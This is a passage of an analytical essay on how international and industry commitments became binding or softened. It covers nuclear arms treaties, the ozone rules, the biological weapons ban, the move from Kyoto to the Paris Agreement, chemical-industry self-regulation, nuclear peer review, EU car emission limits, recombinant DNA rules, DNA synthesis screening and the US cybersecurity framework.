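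*The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats Russia's own claim that the United States had wrongly excluded converted submarine launchers and bombers from its count and was 101 over the limit. The two governments had argued about this since 2018 without either leaving the treaty. An older case also suggests that a treaty can survive a violation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty. It admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled the radar, and the treaty lasted until 2002.

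New technology mattered most for the ABM Treaty. The United States wanted to build missile defences, which the treaty was designed to prevent. Those defences also gave Russia a reason to develop weapons that could evade them, some of which fell outside New START's definitions. But negotiators could sometimes adapt to new weapons. Russia showed its new Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle to American inspectors in 2019 and counted it under New START.

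The main reason American officials gave for letting New START expire was China's growing arsenal. The US Defense Department estimates that China's warheads number in the low 600s, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and expects the total to reach 1,000 by 2030. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China. DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China replies that the United States and Russia must first make large cuts to their own arsenals.

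American planners may reasonably want enough weapons to deter Russia and China together. But the need to deter China doesn't explain why Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, or why the United States couldn't accept a one-year pause while it sought wider talks. In January 2026, Trump said he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese.

Domestic politics made it hard for American presidents to secure treaties, which need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. To get New START approved, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, much as Kennedy had won support for the test ban by funding the laboratories. Changes of president also mattered, since Biden accepted the New START extension that Trump had refused. Defense Daily's *Colby* reports that by August 2026 a senior Pentagon official was arguing that arms control must evolve beyond treaties.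 That suggests the administration may have valued its freedom to add weapons for its own sake.

The breakdown in relations over Ukraine best explains Russia's suspension of New START, but earlier leaders kept nuclear talks separate from their wars. Richard Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after he ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships used. The INF negotiations succeeded while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. In 2023 Russia refused to separate the two. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) points out that Russia's 2025 offer was a serious departure from this position. But Ryabkov still insisted in August 2026 that wider talks on strategic weapons depended on relations as a whole, according to TASS's *Russia open to dialogue on stabilizing strategic stability*.

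Warmer relations between leaders haven't restored the limits either. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) describes an increasingly close relationship between Trump and Putin that worried American allies. On 19 November 2026 the two met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where all three reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it.

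Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same declaration in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with contributing to the INF Treaty and START I, though American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting in Geneva that year to discuss the missiles that the INF Treaty would eliminate. Five nuclear powers, including Russia and the United States, repeated the declaration in January 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later.

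## Which other international commitments hardened, and which softened again?

Nuclear arms control depended on a few rival governments, any of which could wreck an agreement. Most international commitments involve many more states, each with less at stake, and some have become much stricter over time.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. The first treaty on the problem, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, required no cuts. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, 28 countries agreed to share information and to regulate CFCs if the science clearly justified it. They also authorised the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to start negotiating a protocol, a treaty with specific limits.

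Diplomats call this the framework-and-protocol method. States first join a treaty that sets general aims and schedules meetings and scientific reviews, leaving the expensive duties to later protocols. A government can therefore join before it knows what the cuts will cost. Since the Vienna Convention was already legally binding, the ozone rules hardened mainly by becoming more precise.

The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000. The London text, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints, also scheduled a 1992 review aimed at speeding up the cuts. At that review, in Copenhagen, the parties brought the deadline forward to 1996. UNEP reports that production of the controlled chemicals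 fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 in 2010.

The parties could move this quickly because they didn't need a new treaty each time. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets them tighten the limits on any chemical it already covers through a procedure called adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party without ratification, normally six months after formal notice.

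If 110 developing and 40 industrialised countries vote, a tighter limit needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from industrialised ones. If 79 developing and 21 industrialised countries vote in favour, the limit also binds the 50 that voted against it. In practice the parties have settled their adjustments by consensus, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain from holding out. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting, according to the *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*.

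Adding a new chemical to the protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, but the trade rules make it costly to refuse. From 1990, parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties, and from 1993, exports to them. A state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it has joined the rest of the protocol. It can avoid the ban by showing that it meets the limits anyway. A small group of founders usually needs to give reluctant states a reason to join, and these rules provided one.

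Developing countries got more time and money. Those that used less than 0.3 kg per person of the main controlled chemicals could delay the cuts by ten years. If promised funding didn't arrive, a developing country could notify the other parties that it couldn't comply, and they could not begin proceedings against it until they had met to discuss the problem.

Conditions favoured these rules. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after the Vienna Convention, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The rules probably mattered most in countries that had no substitutes of their own and would have had little reason to act without the trade ban and the funding.

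The ozone rules have also survived a serious violation. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Outsiders could detect the violation without inspecting factories. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote in *Ozone Layer Protection* that it expected the ozone layer to recover fully around the middle of the century.

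### Hazardous chemicals and nuclear accidents

Trade in hazardous chemicals is a closer example of a voluntary commitment becoming law. In the 1980s many poor countries were importing pesticides that richer countries had banned, often without knowing about the bans. From 1989 UNEP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization ran a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent. They circulated information about each listed chemical, importing countries said whether they would accept it, and exporting countries were expected to respect the answer.

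More than a hundred governments took part in the voluntary procedure. At the 1992 Rio summit they called for a binding version by 2000, and in 1998 they adopted the Rotterdam Convention, which made the same procedure compulsory. The convention entered into force in 2004, and the voluntary procedure continued in the meantime. This is good evidence that a voluntary trial can show that a rule is workable. By the time negotiations began, governments had appointed officials to handle the notices and had learned what information importers needed.

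The convention also required fairly little of exporters. It doesn't ban any chemical, and exporters may keep selling to any country that consents. Even so, it has been difficult to extend, because the parties must agree by consensus to add a chemical to the list. Since 2006 a few states, including Russia and Kazakhstan, have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos. Under the ozone rules for adjusting existing limits, the other parties could eventually have outvoted such a small group.

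The rules on reporting nuclear accidents hardened much faster. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what a government should tell its neighbours after a radioactive release. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Experts drafted a convention that summer, and governments adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

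The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force a month later, because it needed only three states to consent, compared with 44 for the nuclear test ban treaty. The accident clearly caused the convention. The guidelines probably saved the drafters some time by setting out what a useful notice should contain, but they had existed for more than a year without leading to a treaty.

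The new duty also placed little burden on states and was easy to avoid. A state must report a release that could be of "radiological safety significance" to another state, but it makes that judgement itself. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility, and no state reported an accident. The convention has no inspectors who could have settled the matter.

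### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The ban on biological weapons became law without any real means of verification. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. The United States then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for anything other than peaceful purposes.

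A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, like the council's other permanent members, could veto an investigation of itself. Soon after signing, it greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and the truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

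By Kydd's reasoning about costly signals, Nixon's announcement could not have reassured Moscow much. His advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the sacrifice was small. Soviet officials also could not check that the sacrifice was real. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had only hidden their work more carefully.

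Nixon probably could not have won inspections by keeping the weapons until the Soviet Union agreed, because the Soviet Union was also refusing inspectors in nuclear talks and did not accept them until Gorbachev came to power. The convention did at least make the American decision harder for a later president to reverse. It also gave other countries a clear rule, which most appear to have followed.

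In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and admit inspectors. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss a determined cheat while exposing the secrets of its drug companies and defence research. The first objection was serious, because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon and can destroy the evidence quickly, whereas a missile silo stays visible for years. But nothing replaced the draft, and two decades later the convention still had no inspectors.

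### From Kyoto's limits to the Paris pledges

Climate negotiators copied the framework-and-protocol method from the ozone treaties. The UN climate convention of 1992 set general aims. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each industrialised country, but no developing country, a binding limit on its greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–12. Together, the limits amounted to a cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels.

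Before the talks ended, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries in this way. President Clinton signed the protocol but never submitted it for approval, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it, then left in 2012 when it was far above its limit. Under Kyoto's penalties, a country that exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes was supposed to lose 13 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period. But a country could avoid this by leaving, as Canada did, or by refusing a limit for the next period, as Japan and Russia did for 2013–20. The amendment containing the 2013–20 limits entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

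Governments had already changed course at Copenhagen in 2009, when they began to announce targets that they chose for themselves. Lawrence and Wong (2017), in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, describe the argument that followed over whether a new agreement should make such targets binding. The European Union, small island states and many African countries wanted binding targets. The United States needed an agreement that the President could accept without the Senate, which ruled them out. Japan, China and eventually India also came to favour voluntary targets.

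The result, in 2015, was a binding treaty in which the most important promises are not binding.

| What the Paris Agreement expects of each country | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Prepare and publish a national target, and renew it | Binding |
| Take domestic measures aimed at meeting the target | Binding, but the country chooses the measures |
| Report its emissions and progress | Binding |
| Make each target more ambitious than the last | Unclear, because the text uses "will" instead of "shall" |
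| Meet the target | Not binding |

A country therefore breaks the agreement if it never publishes a target, but not if it promises a 40 per cent cut, makes a genuine effort and achieves only 25 per cent. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) note in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that the agreement says rich countries "should" adopt economy-wide emission cuts, and that the Obama administration relied on the choice of "should" over "shall" to join without asking Congress.

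If a president joins an agreement without Senate approval, the next president can leave it without asking the Senate. According to Lawrence and Wong, the negotiators of the Paris Agreement had this in mind and delayed any exit. A party has to wait three years after the agreement enters into force before giving notice, and then another year before it can leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a member until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined early in 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and because the three years had already passed, the United States left in January 2026. That month his administration also announced that it would leave the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved and on which both Kyoto and Paris were built.

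The move from Kyoto to Paris replaced binding emissions targets with voluntary ones, but the newer agreement covers far more of the world's emissions. A binding treaty that covered a quarter of emissions and cut them by 20 per cent would lower the world total by 5 per cent. If countries with 95 per cent of emissions pledged the same cut and delivered only half of it, the total would fall by 9.5 per cent. Lawrence and Wong accept that voluntary targets were arguably the only politically feasible choice in 2015, but they think the choice reduced the agreement's likely effect. They point out that the first round of pledges would have allowed warming of up to 3°C even if countries had kept them. They also concede that studies comparing binding and voluntary commitments have reached mixed results.

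In October 2016, ten months after Paris, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to binding limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they trap a great deal of heat. Most industrialised countries had to cut HFC use by 10 per cent from 2019 and 40 per cent from 2024, and must reach 85 per cent by 2036. The amendment had more than 100 ratifications by 2020, and UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* estimates that it will avoid about 0.4°C of warming.

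The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, though it would almost certainly have rejected binding targets in the Paris Agreement. American companies made the chemicals that replace HFCs and wanted the market. Governments could also use an existing treaty with a fund, a reporting system and trade rules. Replacing HFCs is much cheaper than replacing coal and oil, so Kigali doesn't show that a better-designed climate treaty would have succeeded. But Kigali does make it hard to blame the softening of climate targets on a general dislike of binding environmental law.

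### How often do voluntary commitments harden?

These cases can't show how often voluntary commitments become binding, because they are all well known, and a promise that leads to a treaty is much more likely to become well known. Suppose governments make 1,000 voluntary commitments and 50 of them harden. If historians write about 20 of those 50 and only five of the other 950, 80 per cent of the commitments in their books will have hardened, compared with 5 per cent of all commitments.

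A reliable estimate of how often commitments harden or soften would need a list compiled without knowing how they turned out. Bradley and colleagues came closest to compiling one for the United States. They collected more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements and over 800 joint statements from the past three decades, using public records, information requests to more than 20 agencies and lawsuits against three of them. The collection is far from complete. The Defense Department alone identified 6,000 documents that might qualify but had handed over only several hundred.

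Bradley and colleagues did not track how many of the agreements later became binding, but some of their figures suggest that the share is low. One government lawyer told them that the Defense Department makes "many hundreds and hundreds" of non-binding agreements a year. In 2022 the State Department's official series listed 62 binding executive agreements, which the President makes without the Senate's treaty procedure. Even if the whole government made only 500 non-binding agreements a year, and each of the 62 had replaced a different one, the rate would be about one in eight. This is only a rough ceiling, because the series may miss some agreements, a single treaty can replace several informal ones, and Congress can write a promise into domestic law without a treaty.

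Most of these agreements were probably never meant to become binding. More than half deal with cooperation between regulators, and about as many with exchanging information. If one side stops sharing, the other can stop too, so neither has much need for a legal remedy. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said her office avoids binding agreements because Congress might cut the money it needs to carry them out. Counting these agreements as failures would make voluntary commitments look worse than they are.

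Some officials use non-binding agreements as a first step. A lawyer in the Justice Department's antitrust division called them "trust-building exercises" that might later lead to something binding. But the department itself sought binding agreements when it was trying to spread the American model of competition law, and became more cautious about them once the model had caught on. Governments in general also seem to be moving toward non-binding agreements. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and President Obama about five, while the number of non-binding agreements grew. Most of the foreign officials and scholars whom Bradley and colleagues surveyed reported similar growth in their own countries.

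Treaties that governments have signed but not ratified are easier to count, because the United Nations keeps public records of both steps. *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, by Elsig and Milewicz, covers 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 that were open to every state. Countries that participated more in the negotiations were more likely to sign, but not necessarily to ratify. The leading signatories were almost all established Western democracies, while new democracies in Eastern Europe ranked highest for ratification. Elsig and Milewicz argue that diplomats become attached to a text they helped to write and urge their governments to sign it, but have little influence over the parliaments that must approve it.

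The count also depends heavily on when it is made. A 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism had 42 signatories before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 131 three months later. Many of the new signatories were slow to ratify, so a study in 2003 would have counted them as stalled, but nearly every state has since joined. Counting ratifications can also overstate how far a commitment has hardened. The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force, although about 95 per cent of its signatories have ratified it.

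Even complete records would not show whether starting with a voluntary commitment helps, because governments choose which form to use. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, found that global environmental treaties with a larger share of democratic members were less likely to be hard law. They suggest that elected leaders avoid strict treaties because voters might punish them for a breach. If that is right, some governments choose soft agreements because they take the risk of breaking a promise seriously. A low rate of hardening among those agreements would then be weak evidence of whether the governments keep them.

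Better records may eventually narrow the range. Since September 2023, a US law has required the government to report its more significant non-binding agreements to Congress and publish them. Researchers will be able to track those agreements from the start, although the law exempts the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

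## What happened when earlier industries promised to regulate themselves?

Nobody has good figures on how often voluntary commitments become binding, but economists have measured what one large industry's promise achieved. From 1987, American factories had to report their toxic releases to the government. Two years later, the chemical industry promised to reduce its pollution, and outsiders could use these reports to compare the companies that had made the promise with those that hadn't.

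### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public already distrusted chemical companies and did not distinguish between them, so careful firms suffered for the failures of careless ones. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association started a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the country's chemicals.

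King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes the programme's six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The codes listed practices but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying by how much, so King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and competition law limited the penalties it could impose.

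King and Lenox studied the emissions of 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate. Total emissions would have been misleading because large plants emit more and some products are dirtier to make.

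The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than the others. After 1990 their scores improved more slowly, by 0.045 standard deviations a year. That difference is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. King and Lenox then compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left. The estimate was still negative, but no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so this test had little data. Neither test showed any sign that membership sped up improvement.

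The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in these years. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, but members' rose by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. They also note a more innocent explanation for the members' slow progress. If members had reported their emissions more fully than other firms at the start, they would have looked dirtier than they were and had less room to improve.

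A firm might also have joined because it was already struggling to cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking for influences that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, and its membership would then cover a plant in Louisiana that was under no such pressure. The method assumes that Dow would not use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant anyway.

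In the published study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of normal progress. It is less clear why the promise would have made pollution worse. King and Lenox had suggested that membership makes firms look alike to outsiders, so poor performers face less pressure to improve.

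Membership seems to have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions. Estimates for the same years range from 0.66 to nearly three fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. A firm has a stronger reason of its own to follow good advice about accidents, because an explosion can destroy its equipment and kill its workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

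### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would certify every member. By then, US law covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original codes, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. The association had started the programme partly because it expected stricter regulation after the Bhopal disaster. Some critics believe it hoped to prevent those laws. If so, it failed, though it may have delayed or softened some of them.

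Certification began in 2005, and every member had to pass its first audit by the end of 2007. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

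The most likely reason is that the auditors checked only whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, so no level of emissions would cause it to fail. King has argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care had added the checks, but its members still faced little pressure from anyone who could punish a bad result.

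### INPO: peer review with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators had more to fear from one another's mistakes. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company running a commercial reactor in the United States joined. INPO sends a team to each plant to watch the staff work and grade the plant. The teams include engineers from other companies.

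INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have generated at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 per cent, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier rates. These are INPO's own figures, and every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, supervised the same plants throughout.

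INPO can suspend a member that refuses to improve. It had never done so by 2007, but suspension would have been very expensive, unlike expulsion from the chemical association. The operators have authorised INPO to share its evaluations with their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance. The NRC can order a reactor to stop, which is a far heavier penalty for its owner than embarrassment in front of other executives.

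Other conditions favoured INPO. It had only 27 members in 2007, and King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between its members when INPO was founded. In a slide presentation, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also stresses the shared crisis, a strong leader from one of the utilities and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission wanted the oil industry to set up a similar body, but drilling companies lacked an equally strong history of compulsory membership or shared insurance.

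Even with these advantages, peer review was slow to work at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter that the company sent to the NRC in January 1988 (Austin 1988). INPO had found "clear evidence of declining performance" in December 1984. A year later it put the plant in the lowest of its five categories, and Pate warned the company's chief executive that standards were unacceptably low. The company drew up improvement plans and replaced some managers, but many of the problems continued.

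On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on duty. Witnesses told the company's investigators that operators had also played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room. That September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, said the plant would not restart any time soon (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). In 1988 NRC staff proposed penalties for the operators as well as the company (Stello, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, 1988).

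INPO's inspections were good at finding problems and had identified the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but INPO could not get a defensive management to fix it through private letters. The regulator's private warnings in 1986 also failed. The company accepted full responsibility and looked outside for someone to run its nuclear business only after the regulator stopped the reactors, and even then it took most of a year.

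### European cars: 140 grams per kilometre

In July 1998 the European car makers' trade association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that by 2008 its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, about 25 per cent less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise for 2009. EU governments already had a more ambitious goal of 120 g/km by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, and they hoped that fuel-economy labels and taxes would make up the difference.

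| Year | Average for new cars sold in the EU (g/km) |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 |
| 2000 | 172 |
| 2006 | 161 |
| 2008 | 154 |
| 2010 | 140 |
| 2013 | 127 |
| 2015 | 120 |

The car makers reached their interim target for 2003 but missed the final one. Engines became more efficient and buyers switched to diesel, but cars also grew heavier and more powerful, which offset part of the gain. The design of the promise did not help, because it set a target for the average across the car makers' association, ACEA, but none for each company. A manufacturer that sold more large cars kept all the profit and ACEA had no power to fine it, while all manufacturers would face the consequences of a missed target.

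Instead of limiting emissions, governments could tax high-emission cars more heavily, and several did. A common European tax needed every government's consent, which the Commission could not get. In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the carmakers' promise would fail, and that December it proposed a binding limit. The industry wanted more time, and Germany, whose manufacturers specialised in large cars, fought for easier terms.

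The EU adopted the regulation in April 2009. It set an average of 130 g/km, which applied to 65 per cent of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. The target for 2020 was 95 g/km. Each manufacturer got its own limit, adjusted for the weight of its cars. At first, a company that exceeded its limit had to pay €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and was 10 grams over would owe €710 million.

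Average emissions fell by about 2 g/km a year from 1995 to 2006, and by almost 5 g/km a year over the next seven years. The threat of payments probably explains much of the difference, but petrol was also expensive in 2008, the financial crisis pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and several countries began to tax cars by their emissions. The improvement was also smaller than it looked, because the law relied on laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted 9 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 42 per cent more in 2015. On those figures, real emissions fell by only about 8 per cent between those years, while official emissions fell by about 30 per cent.

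The earlier model of forestalling fits part of this history. The binding limit was looser than the goal governments had set before the promise, and it applied in full five years after the last date for that goal. But governments may not have been able to agree on a law in 1998. By the end of the promise, they also had a decade of emissions data and a target the industry had clearly missed, which made a law much easier to justify.

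### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

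About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the risk. Dangerous experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments would remain off limits.

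The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. NIH could withdraw money from an institution that broke them, although they were not law. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and NIH cut off some of his funding. But companies that paid for their own research had no NIH grants to lose, so they were free to ignore the guidelines, although most said they would follow them.

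Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, closed this gap in February 1977 by making the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city. It had halted the riskier experiments the year before. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to do something similar nationally, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a new commission to regulate the research. None passed.

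Biologists lobbied hard against these bills and could point to the guidelines as proof that they were already being careful. The guidelines therefore helped to forestall a law, but new evidence was also making the dangers look smaller. Experiments suggested that bacteria sometimes exchanged DNA with other species in nature, and that the standard laboratory strain was unlikely to survive in people. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977.

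NIH then relaxed the guidelines in several stages from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them. In 1982 its advisers rejected a proposal to make the remaining guidelines entirely voluntary. Relaxing the guidelines was a reasonable reversal, since laboratories had done thousands of experiments and nobody had traced an illness to them. If Congress had passed a statute in 1977, the rules would have been harder to loosen.

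The arrangement depended on the good judgement of the agency and its scientific advisers. Because they also had an interest in letting the research proceed, they might have been slow to tighten the rules if the early fears had proved right. As companies began to sell products, other agencies gained a stronger means of control. A firm that wanted to sell genetically engineered insulin needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration whether or not it had received a research grant.

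### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

By the 2000s a laboratory could send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. In 2006 the British newspaper The Guardian had a short piece of the smallpox virus's DNA delivered to a home address in London, showing how little some suppliers checked. In 2009 five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a screening protocol. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and keep records for eight years. The consortium estimated that its members had about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

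The US government issued guidance in 2010, but it was voluntary, and suppliers outside the consortium could still save money by skipping the checks. The saving matters more as DNA gets cheaper. If screening costs $5 an order, it adds 5 per cent to a $100 order but 25 per cent to a $20 one. Membership did not guarantee good screening either. Researchers at MIT later ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

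In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that attached a condition to federal research funding, as NIH had done in 1976. Researchers with federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that declared they screened their orders. A supplier could refuse, but it would lose those customers. The condition was due to apply from 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days with one that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". They missed the deadline and still had not issued a replacement at the start of 2026. The order was meant to strengthen the rule, but it left funding agencies without a settled rule to apply.

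Even when a funding condition of this kind works, it only gives suppliers a reason to screen if they want publicly funded customers. That leaves a large gap, because a supplier can do without those customers and a would-be attacker can pay with private money. In his order, Trump recognised the problem and asked officials to propose legislation if they lacked the authority to fix it. In early 2026 a bipartisan Senate bill proposed having the Commerce Department regulate suppliers directly. The European Commission had already proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a wider law on biotechnology. Both proposals needed legislators' approval, and in the meantime the companies that had screened voluntarily since 2009 still faced competitors that didn't have to screen.

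### Cybersecurity: compulsory for the government

*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, compares two American attempts to turn voluntary digital standards into firmer rules. Liu uses the comparison to judge what might become of the June 2026 federal order that invites AI developers to submit new models for review.

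In 2013, after several large data breaches, President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing cybersecurity risk. NIST published it in 2014. The first version divided an organisation's cybersecurity work into five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. Congress gave NIST a continuing role in 2014 but kept the framework voluntary.

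The framework became compulsory for federal agencies in two steps. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act already required each agency to have its security audited every year. In 2016 officials rearranged the audit questions to match the framework's five functions, so agencies began working with it before they had to adopt it. In 2017 President Trump ordered them to use it, and his budget office gave them 90 days to report on their risks and how they were applying the framework. An agency that did badly could lose part of its IT budget.

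This worked quickly because the executive branch was giving orders to itself. Auditors, security officers and budget reviews were already in place, and the change required no new law. But the method depended on old laws, since Congress had created the audits and approved the budgets. The 2017 order is as easy to revoke as any other, and officials can rewrite the audit questions.

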